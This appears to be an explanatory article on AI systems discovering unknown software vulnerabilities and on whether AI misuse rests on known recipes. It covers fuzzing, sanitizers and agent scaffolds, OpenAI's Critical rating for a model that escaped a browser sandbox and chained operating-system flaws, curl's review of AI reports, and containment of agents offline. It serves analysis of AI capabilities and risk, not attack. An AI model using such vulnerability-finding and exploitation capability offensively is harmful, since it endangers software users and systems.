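# AI discovery of unknown software vulnerabilities, and the claim that AI misuse rests on known recipes

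## What AI systems have found, and the terms needed to discuss it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owners did not allow. For most of the history of computing, finding such flaws took skilled people and a lot of patience. Since late 2024, AI systems, mostly large language models that can run programming tools, have also found vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, one at a time at first and in the thousands by 2026.

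One view of AI misuse holds that AI helps wrongdoers mainly by giving them known recipes, meaning procedures that other people have already worked out and written down. Whether an AI's discovery of an unreported flaw counts against this view depends on how the system found the flaw and what an attacker could do with it. Such a discovery seems to count against the view because nobody can look up a flaw that nobody has described. However, the flaw may be an old mistake in a new place, which the model recognised because its training data held hundreds of similar ones. In that case, the system used a known method to find an unknown flaw. A new vulnerability can also be of little use to a criminal.

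### Vulnerabilities, zero-days and exploits

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces vulnerabilities to mistakes in implementation, where the programmer's code departs from the design, or to mistakes in the design itself. Most vulnerabilities that become public receive a number in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each entry is called a CVE.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers, so no fix exists. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a security programme, uses the word in this sense. Others use it more narrowly. The news report *Google* (Greig, 2026), for example, reserves it for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them. The choice of definition greatly changes the counts, because in the wider sense nearly every new flaw that an AI finds starts out as a zero-day, including the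 many that researchers report and criminals never exploit. The wider sense suits a discussion of discovery, which concerns who knew of a flaw and when.

A known vulnerability, or "n-day", is one that has been public for a day or for years, whether or not every user has installed the fix. Finders usually keep a new flaw private at first. By industry convention, they publish it 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

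An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability to cause an effect, from a crash to control of the machine. Vulnerabilities and exploits are easy to confuse in news reports. A vulnerability can exist in a program for decades before anyone writes an exploit for it, and many vulnerabilities never have one.

### One invented flaw, and the tools that might catch it

Suppose a photo album program reads picture files that carry captions. It stores each caption in a buffer, a fixed space in memory with room for 64 bytes, or 64 plain letters. Each file states the length of its caption, and the program copies that many bytes into the buffer. For files in the original format, the program first rejects any caption longer than 64 bytes. Years later, another programmer adds a second format, identified by a four-byte tag, and forgets the check. When the program reads a new-format file with a 100-byte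 caption, it writes 36 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever is stored there.

The missing check is the vulnerability. It is a zero-day until someone tells the developers. Once they publish it, it is a known vulnerability, but it remains open on every computer whose owner has not updated. A file that uses the flaw to crash the program is a modest exploit. One that took over the computer would be much more serious and much harder to build. The flaw also belongs to a bug class, which is a documented kind of flaw. Its class is the buffer overflow, which security catalogues file under out-of-bounds writes. The class is an old one, and a buffer overflow helped the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988.

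Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A crude fuzzer that filled files with random bytes would have to guess the four-byte tag, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, only one of which leads to the faulty copy. At a thousand files a second, that would take about 50 days on average. Practical fuzzers do better because they start from sample files and keep any variation that makes the program run new code. If one of those samples were in the new format, the fuzzer would not have to guess the tag.

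Even then the fuzzer could miss the flaw. A 65-byte caption overflows by one byte, and if nothing important is stored there, the program keeps running and the fuzzer records no crash. Five million new-format files with short captions would run the faulty line five million times without causing an overflow. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had similarly run one line of FFmpeg, a widely used package for handling video, five million times without catching a 16-year-old vulnerability.

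A sanitizer is a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. With the 65-byte caption, the sanitizer stops the album program at the 65th byte and records where the error happened. This confirms that the bug is real, because the error occurred in a running program. But a sanitizer doesn't generate test files. It would miss this bug if every caption in the test set were short, so developers usually run sanitizers and fuzzers together.

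Static analysis examines code without running it. A rule that flags every copy whose length comes from a file would flag the new format. It might well flag the original format too, if the check sits in a distant part of the program, and a person would have to sort the real warning from the false one. CSET describes both fuzzing and static analysis as approximations, and says nothing better is available in general because, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide the interesting properties of every possible program. Knowing exactly what an overflow is therefore does not provide a procedure that finds them all.

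A language model that only reads the code may point out that one format has a length check and the other does not. It may also report a missing check that exists elsewhere, and both answers will sound equally confident. An agent is a language model that can run tools, read the results and continue by itself. It can test a suspected flaw by running the album program on an overlong caption with a sanitizer switched on. If no error appears, it can drop the idea or try another. Agents can also do work that fuzzing requires, such as writing the small programs that feed inputs to the target and interpreting the crashes.

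The scaffold is the software around a model that chooses what the model looks at, runs its tools and checks its answers. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one, which it calls a harness, that helps Claude map a codebase, start other agents to scan it, sort their findings and write reports. Whether an AI system catches the caption flaw can depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. A scaffold that sends the model through every file will reach the caption code, but one that concentrates on passwords and network traffic may never reach it.

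Some flaws escape most of these tools. Suppose the album program also lets any visitor delete other people's pictures because nobody wrote a check on ownership. The deletion runs normally and misuses no memory, so a fuzzer finds no crash and a sanitizer doesn't stop the program. An agent could find the flaw by reading the code, but it would have to work out what the program was meant to allow. Anthropic (2026) lists a similar real flaw in the chat software Rocket.Chat, which let people delete files without logging in, on its public dashboard of disclosed vulnerabilities.

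### New flaws of old kinds

An unknown vulnerability can be of a familiar kind. The album bug is unknown until someone first reports it, although programmers have understood buffer overflows for decades. According to CSET, most of the security issues that people discover each year are variants or instances of earlier patterns, and an entirely new class is uncommon. In the strict sense, a variant repeats the mistake behind an earlier vulnerability elsewhere in the same or related code. The new-format bug would be a variant if the original caption format had also once lacked its check and the developers had fixed it there. Otherwise, it is only another instance of a buffer overflow.

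The flaws that AI systems find fit this description. In early November 2026 the dashboard from Anthropic showed 95 public CVE records, each with a class label. Of these, 45 are out-of-bounds writes, the class of the album bug. Another 15 are use-after-free errors, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already given back, and five are out-of-bounds reads. Most of the remainder also have long-familiar names, such as path traversal and query injection. (A few findings carry two records, so the number of separate bugs is slightly smaller.)

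*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, an analysis by the security vendor Securin, points the same way. Memory corruption made up 57.7% of the class labels on vulnerabilities that AI discovered, against 19.0% for 2026 vulnerabilities as a whole. Injection flaws, in which a program treats untrusted text as a command, made up 3.8% against 20.1%. These shares depend on more than the models' abilities, because people choose the targets, and much of the open-source software on Anthropic's list is written in C or C++, where memory errors are common. Memory errors are also the ones that a sanitizer can easily confirm. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts gave a similar explanation for why AI-discovered flaws tend to carry higher risk ratings, attributing this largely to where research programmes send their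 agents.

A class label also doesn't show how hard a flaw was to find. NSS, the cryptographic library in Firefox, had room for 22 items in a list that could grow to 23. In libexpat, which reads XML documents, the overflow requires a deeply nested document definition together with material from outside the document. Both flaws are out-of-bounds writes. Someone who knows the class knows what goes wrong in each case, but still has to find where and under what conditions it happens.

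### From one bug to thousands

In autumn 2024 Google's agent Big Sleep found its first real-world vulnerability, in the database engine SQLite (Google Project Zero, 2024). In August 2025 the finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, detected 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, according to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*. Early in 2026 Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for flaws. That spring it found more than ten times as many with the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects.

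The share of vulnerabilities that AI now finds is harder to establish. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a count by the news site The Register in which the vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Greig reports that, by Google's figures, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. But these totals include both human and AI discoveries, and CVE records have no standard tag for AI. Markovic notes that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number, so the public data omit some of them. The growth may also slow. In November Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

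Anthropic gives a fuller count for its own models, which shows that any total for AI discoveries depends heavily on the stage at which they are counted. The models had produced 37,966 candidates by early November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, and developers had patched 629 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported.

People outside the companies that build AI models can now use them to find unknown software vulnerabilities. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites. The search took six hours.

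### Three ways to arrive at a bug

Pattern retrieval means finding a bug by recognising that it resembles flaws seen in training or supplied in the prompt. A model trained on thousands of examples of missing length checks could find the album bug this way. Language models are often criticised for mostly reflecting their training data, but CSET argues that this can be a strength in finding vulnerabilities, because so many new ones resemble old ones.

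Systematic search means finding a bug by covering many places or making many attempts and checking each result. Suppose the album program has 2,000 functions and a scaffold asks a model to guess at a bug in each one. If a sanitizer then rejects 1,999 wrong guesses, the model needed very little insight to produce the correct one.

Novel reasoning means finding a bug by working out a combination of conditions that no single known pattern supplies. For example, suppose the album program did check the caption's length in the new format, but later converted the text to an encoding in which each letter takes three bytes. A 30-letter caption would pass the check and then grow to 90 bytes. Suppose also that the conversion happened only if an earlier picture in the same album had changed the language setting. Each piece of code is harmless when read alone, so finding the flaw requires connecting code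 in three different places.

Pattern retrieval fits the known-recipes view well, since the model is applying a lesson that people had already written down. Novel reasoning fits it worst. Systematic search is hard to classify because the method is public and mechanical, but it can find a flaw that nobody could have looked up.

One discovery can involve all three. A scaffold might send an agent through every routine that imports pictures, which is search. The agent might recognise a length check that comes too early, which is retrieval, and then work out that only an earlier picture can trigger the conversion, which is reasoning. The bug report would look much the same if the agent had found the flaw by chance on its two-thousandth attempt. To tell how the agent found it, an investigator needs the prompt, the number of failed attempts and a record of what the scaffold supplied.

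## Stating the claim so that a discovery can count against it

The known-recipes view draws on two debates that began separately. Computer scientists have disagreed about whether language models reason or only retrieve what people have written. Policy researchers have disagreed about how much harm AI makes possible beyond what a search engine allows. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because a model could reason well and still give criminals little extra help, or only retrieve and help them a great deal.

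### Retrieval and the Blocks World test

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies planning, argued in a column for Communications of the ACM that language models do "universal approximate retrieval", and repeated the argument in a revised version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model generates a likely continuation word by word, so its text can be new and still come from patterns in the training data.

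Kambhampati's group tested models on planning problems, including Blocks World, a standard puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-3 did badly in 2022. GPT-4 later produced correct plans for about 30% of the Blocks World problems, and for fewer in other domains. To find out whether this improvement came from planning or from a larger store of examples, the researchers changed the names of the actions and objects but kept the rules the same. Ordinary planning programs had no trouble with the renamed problems, since they work from the rules. GPT-4's score collapsed, which Kambhampati took as a sign that it had been retrieving examples rather than planning. The column compares the problem to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something about the first candidates who heard it but now mostly shows who has practised.

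This view is compatible with AI systems finding unknown vulnerabilities. Kambhampati recommended using language models to generate ideas, with an external program or a human expert checking each one. An agent that guesses at bugs and checks every guess with a sanitizer works in much the same way. Kambhampati also warned that when people who know the right answer keep prompting a model until it gives that answer, they may be doing the reasoning themselves. The horse Clever Hans similarly seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. A security expert who steers a model towards a suspicious file raises the same doubt.

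### How later models did

In September 2024 Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1 solved 52.8% of the disguised Blocks World problems, far more than any earlier model. The group titled that part of the paper "From Approximate Retrieval to Approximate Reasoning". In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), they wrote that o1 seemed to add something like slow, deliberate thought to an underlying language model. But o1 was still a weak planner. It scored 37.3% when the group replaced the names with random ones, while Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in about a tenth of a second.

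The gap between original and disguised problems then narrowed. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested several generations of models on a set of competition problems. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks in their original wording and none in disguise, the same collapse that Kambhampati saw. GPT-5 solved 205 in the original wording and 152 in disguise. The researchers attribute this improvement to training for problems that require reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the disguised domains despite their new names. On the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original wording. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs that solve whole families of planning problems. The models sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the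 words, so that "at dog kitchen" became "p2 o1 o3". This result is hard to explain if the models depend on familiar wording.

The 30% figure therefore describes GPT-4 and no longer supports a claim about what language models can do. The method is still useful, because an investigator can change the surface of a problem, keep its logic and see how much performance drops. The disguise can fail, though, as it did when Gemini recognized four domains. A planning puzzle comes with all its rules, whereas an agent looking for a vulnerability has to work out from the code which rules matter, so good planning scores don't show how a model finds bugs.

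### Harm beyond what is already public

The misuse half of the view comes from work on marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined this as how much a model with downloadable weights increases harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method: specifying the threat, examining the risk that exists without the model, examining the existing defences, gathering evidence of the risk the model adds, assessing how hard that added risk is to defend against, and stating the remaining uncertainty.

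For the photo album program, the threat might be a criminal who wants to take over users' computers through a picture file, and the defence is an update the developers can send out. Without AI, the criminal could run a fuzzer or hire someone to read the code. The AI's contribution is the money, time and skill it saves compared with those options. If a fuzzer would have found the flaw in an afternoon, the model adds very little, however sophisticated its method.

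In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated vulnerability detection to be low, where people already had experience with earlier tools. This was months before Google's Big Sleep found its flaw in SQLite, so their judgement concerns much weaker models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still uses this comparison. It treats the added risk as minimal where a model only copies abilities that are easy to get elsewhere, and notes that most evaluations still don't measure models against such baselines.

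The definition of marginal risk doesn't depend on how a model produces its help. Concluding that a model adds little risk because it only retrieves public material assumes that the material is already easy to use, and often it isn't. An exploit may be public but understood by only a few specialists, and an AI that explains it to a beginner could add a lot of risk without contributing any new ideas.

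"Retrieval-sufficiency thesis" is a label for a family of claims that join these two lines of thought. Kambhampati's column is about planning, and the closest it comes to discussing danger is a joke that anyone could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. The claims in the family share the idea that AI helps wrongdoers mainly by supplying known procedures, but they differ so much in strength that one discovery can support one of them and refute another.

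### Sufficiency, dominance and ceiling

Misuse uplift is the increase in the harm a person can do beyond what they could do by means already available. The sufficiency claim is that retrieving known procedures is enough for serious misuse uplift. The dominance claim is that most misuse uplift comes from known procedures. The ceiling claim is that language models can only retrieve and recombine what they have seen.

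| | The system found the bug by pattern retrieval | The system found the bug by systematic search | The system found the bug by novel reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficiency claim** | Supports it, if an attacker could do serious harm with the bug | Leaves it standing, and shows that a public, mechanical method may also be enough | Leaves it standing, and shows another route to harm |
| **Dominance claim** | Fits it, if "known procedures" include known ways of finding bugs | Counts against it only if bugs found this way account for most of the uplift | Counts against it only if bugs found this way account for most of the uplift |
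| **Ceiling claim** | Predicts this | Allows this, because a checker can pick out a lucky guess | Rules this out |

A second route to harm cannot refute the sufficiency claim. A burglar who picks the lock doesn't disprove that a stolen key is enough to get into the house. Evidence against the sufficiency claim would have to concern known procedures. For example, an experiment might show that people who get them from an AI do no better than people with a search engine.

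The claim is about AI misuse as a whole, so testing whether known recipes dominate requires evidence from many cases. A discovery's effect on the claim depends on how widely criminals use it, so an unremarkable one used in a thousand break-ins would matter far more than a brilliant one that no criminal uses. Records of real attacks are the natural place to look for this evidence.

The ceiling claim is the easiest of the three to refute, since one well-documented case of novel reasoning would be enough. But "recombine" is a loose word. If it can cover any result, no discovery could count against the claim, and the claim would predict nothing.

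"Known procedures" is also ambiguous. In the narrow sense, a known procedure is a published way to attack a published flaw. In the wider sense, it includes published advice on finding flaws, such as the rule that a programmer should check every length before copying. Suppose a model applies that rule to the album program and finds the missing check in the new caption format. This supports the sufficiency claim in the wider sense, because the model used only familiar knowledge. It also shows that retrieval can lead to more than written recipes contain, because nobody had written about this flaw. People who install every update are protected against the flaws those updates fix, but not against a model that applies old advice to code nobody has checked.

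### Existing and new pathways in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on which capabilities need safeguards, makes a related distinction. It rates a capability High if it significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it presents a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's announcement of the policy contrasted "existing pathways" with "unprecedented new pathways".

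Under OpenAI's thresholds for biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires strong safeguards at the High level, so it already accepts a version of the sufficiency claim, that help with known threats is enough to make severe harm more likely. It also has a Critical level, so it doesn't rely on the ceiling claim.

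OpenAI also requires that the harms it tracks be "net new", meaning that they could not have been caused at that scale, by those actors or at that cost with tools such as those available in 2021. The test concerns the outcome, not the method, so a familiar kind of attack can pass it by becoming cheap enough for a beginner.

For cybersecurity, exploiting unknown flaws can count toward either High or Critical. A model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice, including zero-days. It can reach Critical by developing working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. The zero-day condition for Critical concerns breadth, difficulty and independence, so a model might meet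 it without any new ideas, by recognising old mistakes in a great many places and testing each suspicion.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated no higher than High (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It had also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These results are strong evidence that Astra can do serious offensive work by itself, but they aren't direct evidence of how it finds flaws, because the threshold for Critical doesn't cover that. The thresholds may also change,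 since OpenAI has committed to further developing the framework that sets them (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

### Four levels of novelty

Supporters of the ceiling claim have to state in advance how new a discovery must be to count against it, or the claim has no fixed meaning. Four levels of novelty cover most cases.

A new instance is a documented kind of flaw in a place where nobody had reported it, like the missing length check in the album program. A variant repeats a particular earlier mistake in the same or related code, so it is closer to what people already know.

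A new combination joins known flaws, or behaviours that are harmless alone, in a way nobody had described. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, gives a real example in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). Web applications built with the Rails framework accepted input in a data format called YAML, and the code that read it would create any kind of program object the input named. An attacker could choose objects whose start-up code led to running commands. All three details had been in the software for a long time before somebody connected them. The blogger devansh argues in *On LLMs and vulnerability research* that many bugs that feel new are familiar ideas interacting in an odd place. If so, this level is more common than it looks.

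A new class or technique is a kind of flaw, or a way of exploiting flaws, that has no documented precedent. Spectre, a processor flaw disclosed in 2018, began a new class. It let programs steal secrets through traces left by instructions that a processor had started early and then discarded.

The levels measure how far a discovery goes beyond what has been written down. Like class labels, they don't show how hard the flaw was to find. For example, a new combination can be obvious to anyone who reads two files side by side.

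If the ceiling claim means that models can find only new instances and variants, one new combination refutes it, provided that the system worked the combination out and didn't stumble on it by trial. If "recombine" includes new combinations, only a new class or technique would refute the claim. One of Ptacek's colleagues takes roughly that stricter position. He or she agrees that agents will produce working zero-days in almost everything, but regards the results as variations on well-documented themes and doubts that agents can rediscover techniques that experts have never written down. The doubt is reasonable, although human researchers seldom meet that standard either. CSET's observation that entirely new classes are uncommon applies to the whole field. Ptacek replies that most exploit development isn't new science, and that in 15 years of paid work the most consequential findings tended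 to be the boring ones.

### Explanations of the models' success

People who accept that models find real vulnerabilities disagree about why. Ptacek credits stored knowledge combined with search. A leading model has learned the documented bug classes and much about how large programs fit together, such as which parts of the Linux kernel are connected. It can also test its guesses, and it doesn't get bored. Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a simple script to start Claude once for each source file in a project, then had Claude check every report. Starting from different files produced many different attempts at the same code, and almost all the reports that passed the check were correct.

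Willison (2026) summarizes the essay's explanation as built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. This omits the "constraint-solving for reachability and exploitability" that Ptacek also mentions, which means working out whether an attacker's input can get to the flaw and do anything useful there. In the album program, this step connects the early length check to the earlier picture that makes it matter. Ptacek calls this kind of work implicit search, though others would call it reasoning. Part of the disagreement over how models find bugs is about this step.

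Another colleague of Ptacek's expects success to depend more on specialised analysis tools, which would give more of the credit to the scaffold and the people who build it. devansh gives more credit to long reasoning, because models can now use a lot of computation to connect pieces of code, but adds that they need direction. Ptacek predicts that people will do much of this research by pointing an agent at some code and asking for zero-days. devansh considers that a terrible instruction and would supply a threat model and some history. Both write from experience, and neither offers a controlled comparison.

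Anthropic attributes its models' progress to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, models should get better at finding vulnerabilities as they get better at programming and long tasks, even without special security training. They should also do fairly well on flaws unlike any that have been documented. If models instead rely mostly on memorized bug classes, their success should drop sharply as flaws become less familiar. Both explanations predict the same result for an ordinary buffer overflow, so only results on unusual flaws can distinguish them.

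### How much one discovery should change a judgement

The likelihood ratio expresses this numerically:

P(evidence | reasoning) / P(evidence | retrieval)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system can do novel reasoning, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system can only match known patterns. An investigator multiplies the prior odds that the system can do novel reasoning by this ratio. If the ratio is near 1, the evidence is about equally likely either way and should barely change those odds.

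Suppose the investigator starts with a 20% probability that a system can do novel reasoning, which is odds of 1 to 4. The easy bug is the missing length check in the album program. In the hard bug, a caption passes its check and then grows during a conversion that only an earlier picture can trigger. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if it can reason | Probability if it only retrieves | Ratio | New probability of reasoning |
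|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the easy bug in one attempt | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Finds the hard bug in one attempt | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% |
| Finds the hard bug at least once in 100 attempts | nearly 100% | 87% | 1.15 | 22% |

Finding the easy bug provides almost no evidence, because either kind of system would probably find it. Finding the hard bug is strong evidence if the system did it in one attempt. But with 100 independent attempts and a sanitizer to confirm a hit, a system that succeeds only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100), so a success is much weaker evidence. A hint in the prompt also weakens the evidence, because it raises the bottom number.

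The calculation depends on what "retrieval" means. If someone defines it so broadly that it can produce anything reasoning can produce, the ratio of the two probabilities is always 1. The investigator therefore has to fix the definition, including how much novelty it allows, before looking at the result.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model develops exploits for known vulnerabilities. But older vulnerabilities have public write-ups, and a model that had learned them might score well by recall. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 high-severity flaws that became public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra gained control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. During the test it also found two zero-days and used them in an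 exploit.

A model is less likely to recall a newer flaw, so newer flaws increase the ratio. The zero-days increase it further, and Anthropic has argued that they rule out memory altogether. They do rule out memory of a published account of the flaw, but the denominator can still be large when an unreported bug belongs to a familiar class.

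## Confirming that the vulnerability is real and was unknown

A reported zero-day is evidence about an AI system's abilities only if the flaw exists and the system could not have read about it beforehand. A crash or the developers' judgment can usually settle whether the flaw exists. It is harder to establish that the flaw was unknown, because other people may have known about it before the developers did.

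### Crashes, fixes and severity ratings

Memory errors are the easiest to confirm, because a sanitizer detects them independently of the model's analysis of the code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's tests concentrated on them. The group had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 found, and all were genuine. Several hundred runs of Claude Mythos Preview on FFmpeg also produced no false positives.

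A sanitizer crash proves that the program misused memory on a particular input, but not that an outsider could supply that input. Suppose the album program's copying routine overflows on a 100-byte caption, but every path to the routine first shortens captions to 64 bytes. A test that calls the routine directly will crash, and the developers may well fix the bug, but no attacker can exploit it. Having the model check every report, as Carlini does, removes some of these cases but relies on the model's judgement again.

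Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check does not work for logic errors, such as the album program's missing ownership check. Someone has to decide what the program was supposed to allow, and its developers usually know best.

A developer's fix is good evidence that a bug exists, but developers also fix many bugs that pose no security risk. A security advisory is stronger evidence of a vulnerability, because the developers are warning their users that attackers could exploit the software.

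Rating a vulnerability's severity also means judging how much it matters. Anthropic pays outside contractors to check reports before it sends them to developers. Across 198 reports, the contractors' severity rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this held for their remaining findings, they had more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the contractors, so the 89% is weak evidence about how well the model rates minor ones. Contractors who see the model's rating before giving their own may also be influenced by it.

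### What curl's maintainers found

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what happened when its maintainers received a Mythos Preview analysis in May. They had already used several other AI tools on the code, which had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in eight to ten months.

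The new analysis covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, which they rated low. Three were false positives, in which the model had reported shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The team considered the remaining one "just a bug". (The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), counts all four rejected findings as false positives.)

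According to a method note in the analysis, the model checked each finding by rereading the source code. A sanitizer might not have helped with the three false positives, because the model was mistaken about what curl's developers had promised, and a sanitizer has no information about that.

Stenberg, who leads curl's development, concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding flaws than earlier tools. He also wrote that AI tools in general are much better at finding security flaws than traditional code analysers. The analysis described about twenty bugs clearly, with very few false positives.

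Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier AI systems had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. This is plausible for a program as heavily checked as curl, but later scans still turned up flaws. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 vulnerability reports, rating one medium and 44 low. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

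| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report proposed a change that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) correctly identified bugs, but only five (11%) correctly identified vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which explains part of the gap. Stenberg didn't know which model the service uses, so the result can't be compared directly with the one in May.

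A measure such as "within one level" can mislead, because for minor findings a difference of one level can decide whether there is a vulnerability at all. Only four of the 45 ratings matched the maintainers' ratings exactly, but all 45 were within one level if "not a vulnerability" counts as the level below low.

The confirmation rate also depends on who does the confirming. By early November, outside security firms had confirmed about 94% of the Anthropic candidates they had reviewed, compared with the 11% that curl's maintainers accepted. The two groups reviewed different findings, and curl's maintainers knew better what their program is meant to do. Counts of AI discoveries that include low-severity flaws are therefore less certain than counts of serious flaws that developers have accepted.

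### Who already knew about the flaw

"Unknown" can have four meanings, and each calls for different evidence.

| Unknown to | How an investigator can check | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | Ask them, or read their advisory and the history of the code | Whether the flaw is a zero-day |
| The public | Search vulnerability records, bug trackers and old mailing lists | Whether an AI system could have looked it up |
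| Attackers | Look for signs of earlier attacks, although finding none proves little | Whether the discovery gives attackers anything new |
| The model's training data | Search the data, which usually only the company that trained the model can do | Whether the model could have remembered it |

In July 2025, Walker (2025) announced in *A summer of security* that Google's agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, that was "known only to threat actors" and so was new to SQLite's developers. Two days later, Joyce (2025) explained in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google's threat intelligence staff had expected attackers to use the flaw very soon. Big Sleep found it early enough for the developers to fix it before that happened.

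Joyce also wrote that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. This suggests that the agent started with useful clues. Google's staff knew that SQLite contained a flaw worth attacking, and may have known which changes to the code to examine. Neither announcement describes the intelligence or what the agent received. Like a hint in a prompt, such clues make the find weaker evidence of reasoning. The find is still good evidence that AI can help defenders, and it gave the attackers nothing new because they already knew about the flaw.

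Developers can also find a flaw at about the same time as an AI system. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found some real flaws in addition to the planted ones, and the maintainers of one project found and fixed one of the real flaws in parallel. Whether that flaw was still a zero-day when the AI system found it depends on who discovered it first.

The exact date matters because a fix to open-source software becomes public as soon as the developers add it to the shared code, sometimes well before they publish an advisory. An agent with internet access could read the fix and report the flaw as its own discovery. Carlini and colleagues prevented this by running their agents in containers cut off from the internet. But an isolated agent can still use what the model learned in training and any files in the container.

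### Whether a model can remember an unreported flaw

Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days because Mythos Preview, when asked to exploit a set of known Linux kernel vulnerabilities, had in a few cases referred from memory to published walkthroughs. They argue that a zero-day can't have appeared in the training data, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

A model can remember only what it saw in training, so it can't have recalled a report of this flaw if nobody had published one. But a flaw "unknown to the developers" may still have been reported publicly. For example, a user of the album program might have described the crash years ago on a forum that no developer reads.

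The argument also doesn't rule out that the model recalled a report about different software. Programmers copy code between projects, and each copy can carry the same mistake. If somebody reports the flaw in one copy, the others remain vulnerable until their own developers fix them. A model that learned about the reported flaw might then recognise it in a copy that nobody had examined. The flaw in that copy would be a true zero-day, even though a description of the same mistake had been public for years. One of Anthropic's main examples of a Mythos Preview discovery has a matching flaw of this kind in other software.

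### A flaw in FreeBSD and its twin in Kerberos

FreeBSD is an open-source operating system. On 26 March 2026, the FreeBSD project announced the vulnerability CVE-2026-4747 in an advisory and credited its discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" (FreeBSD, 2026). The flaw was in code for RPCSEC_GSS, a protocol that lets a file server check who sent a request and whether anyone has altered it.

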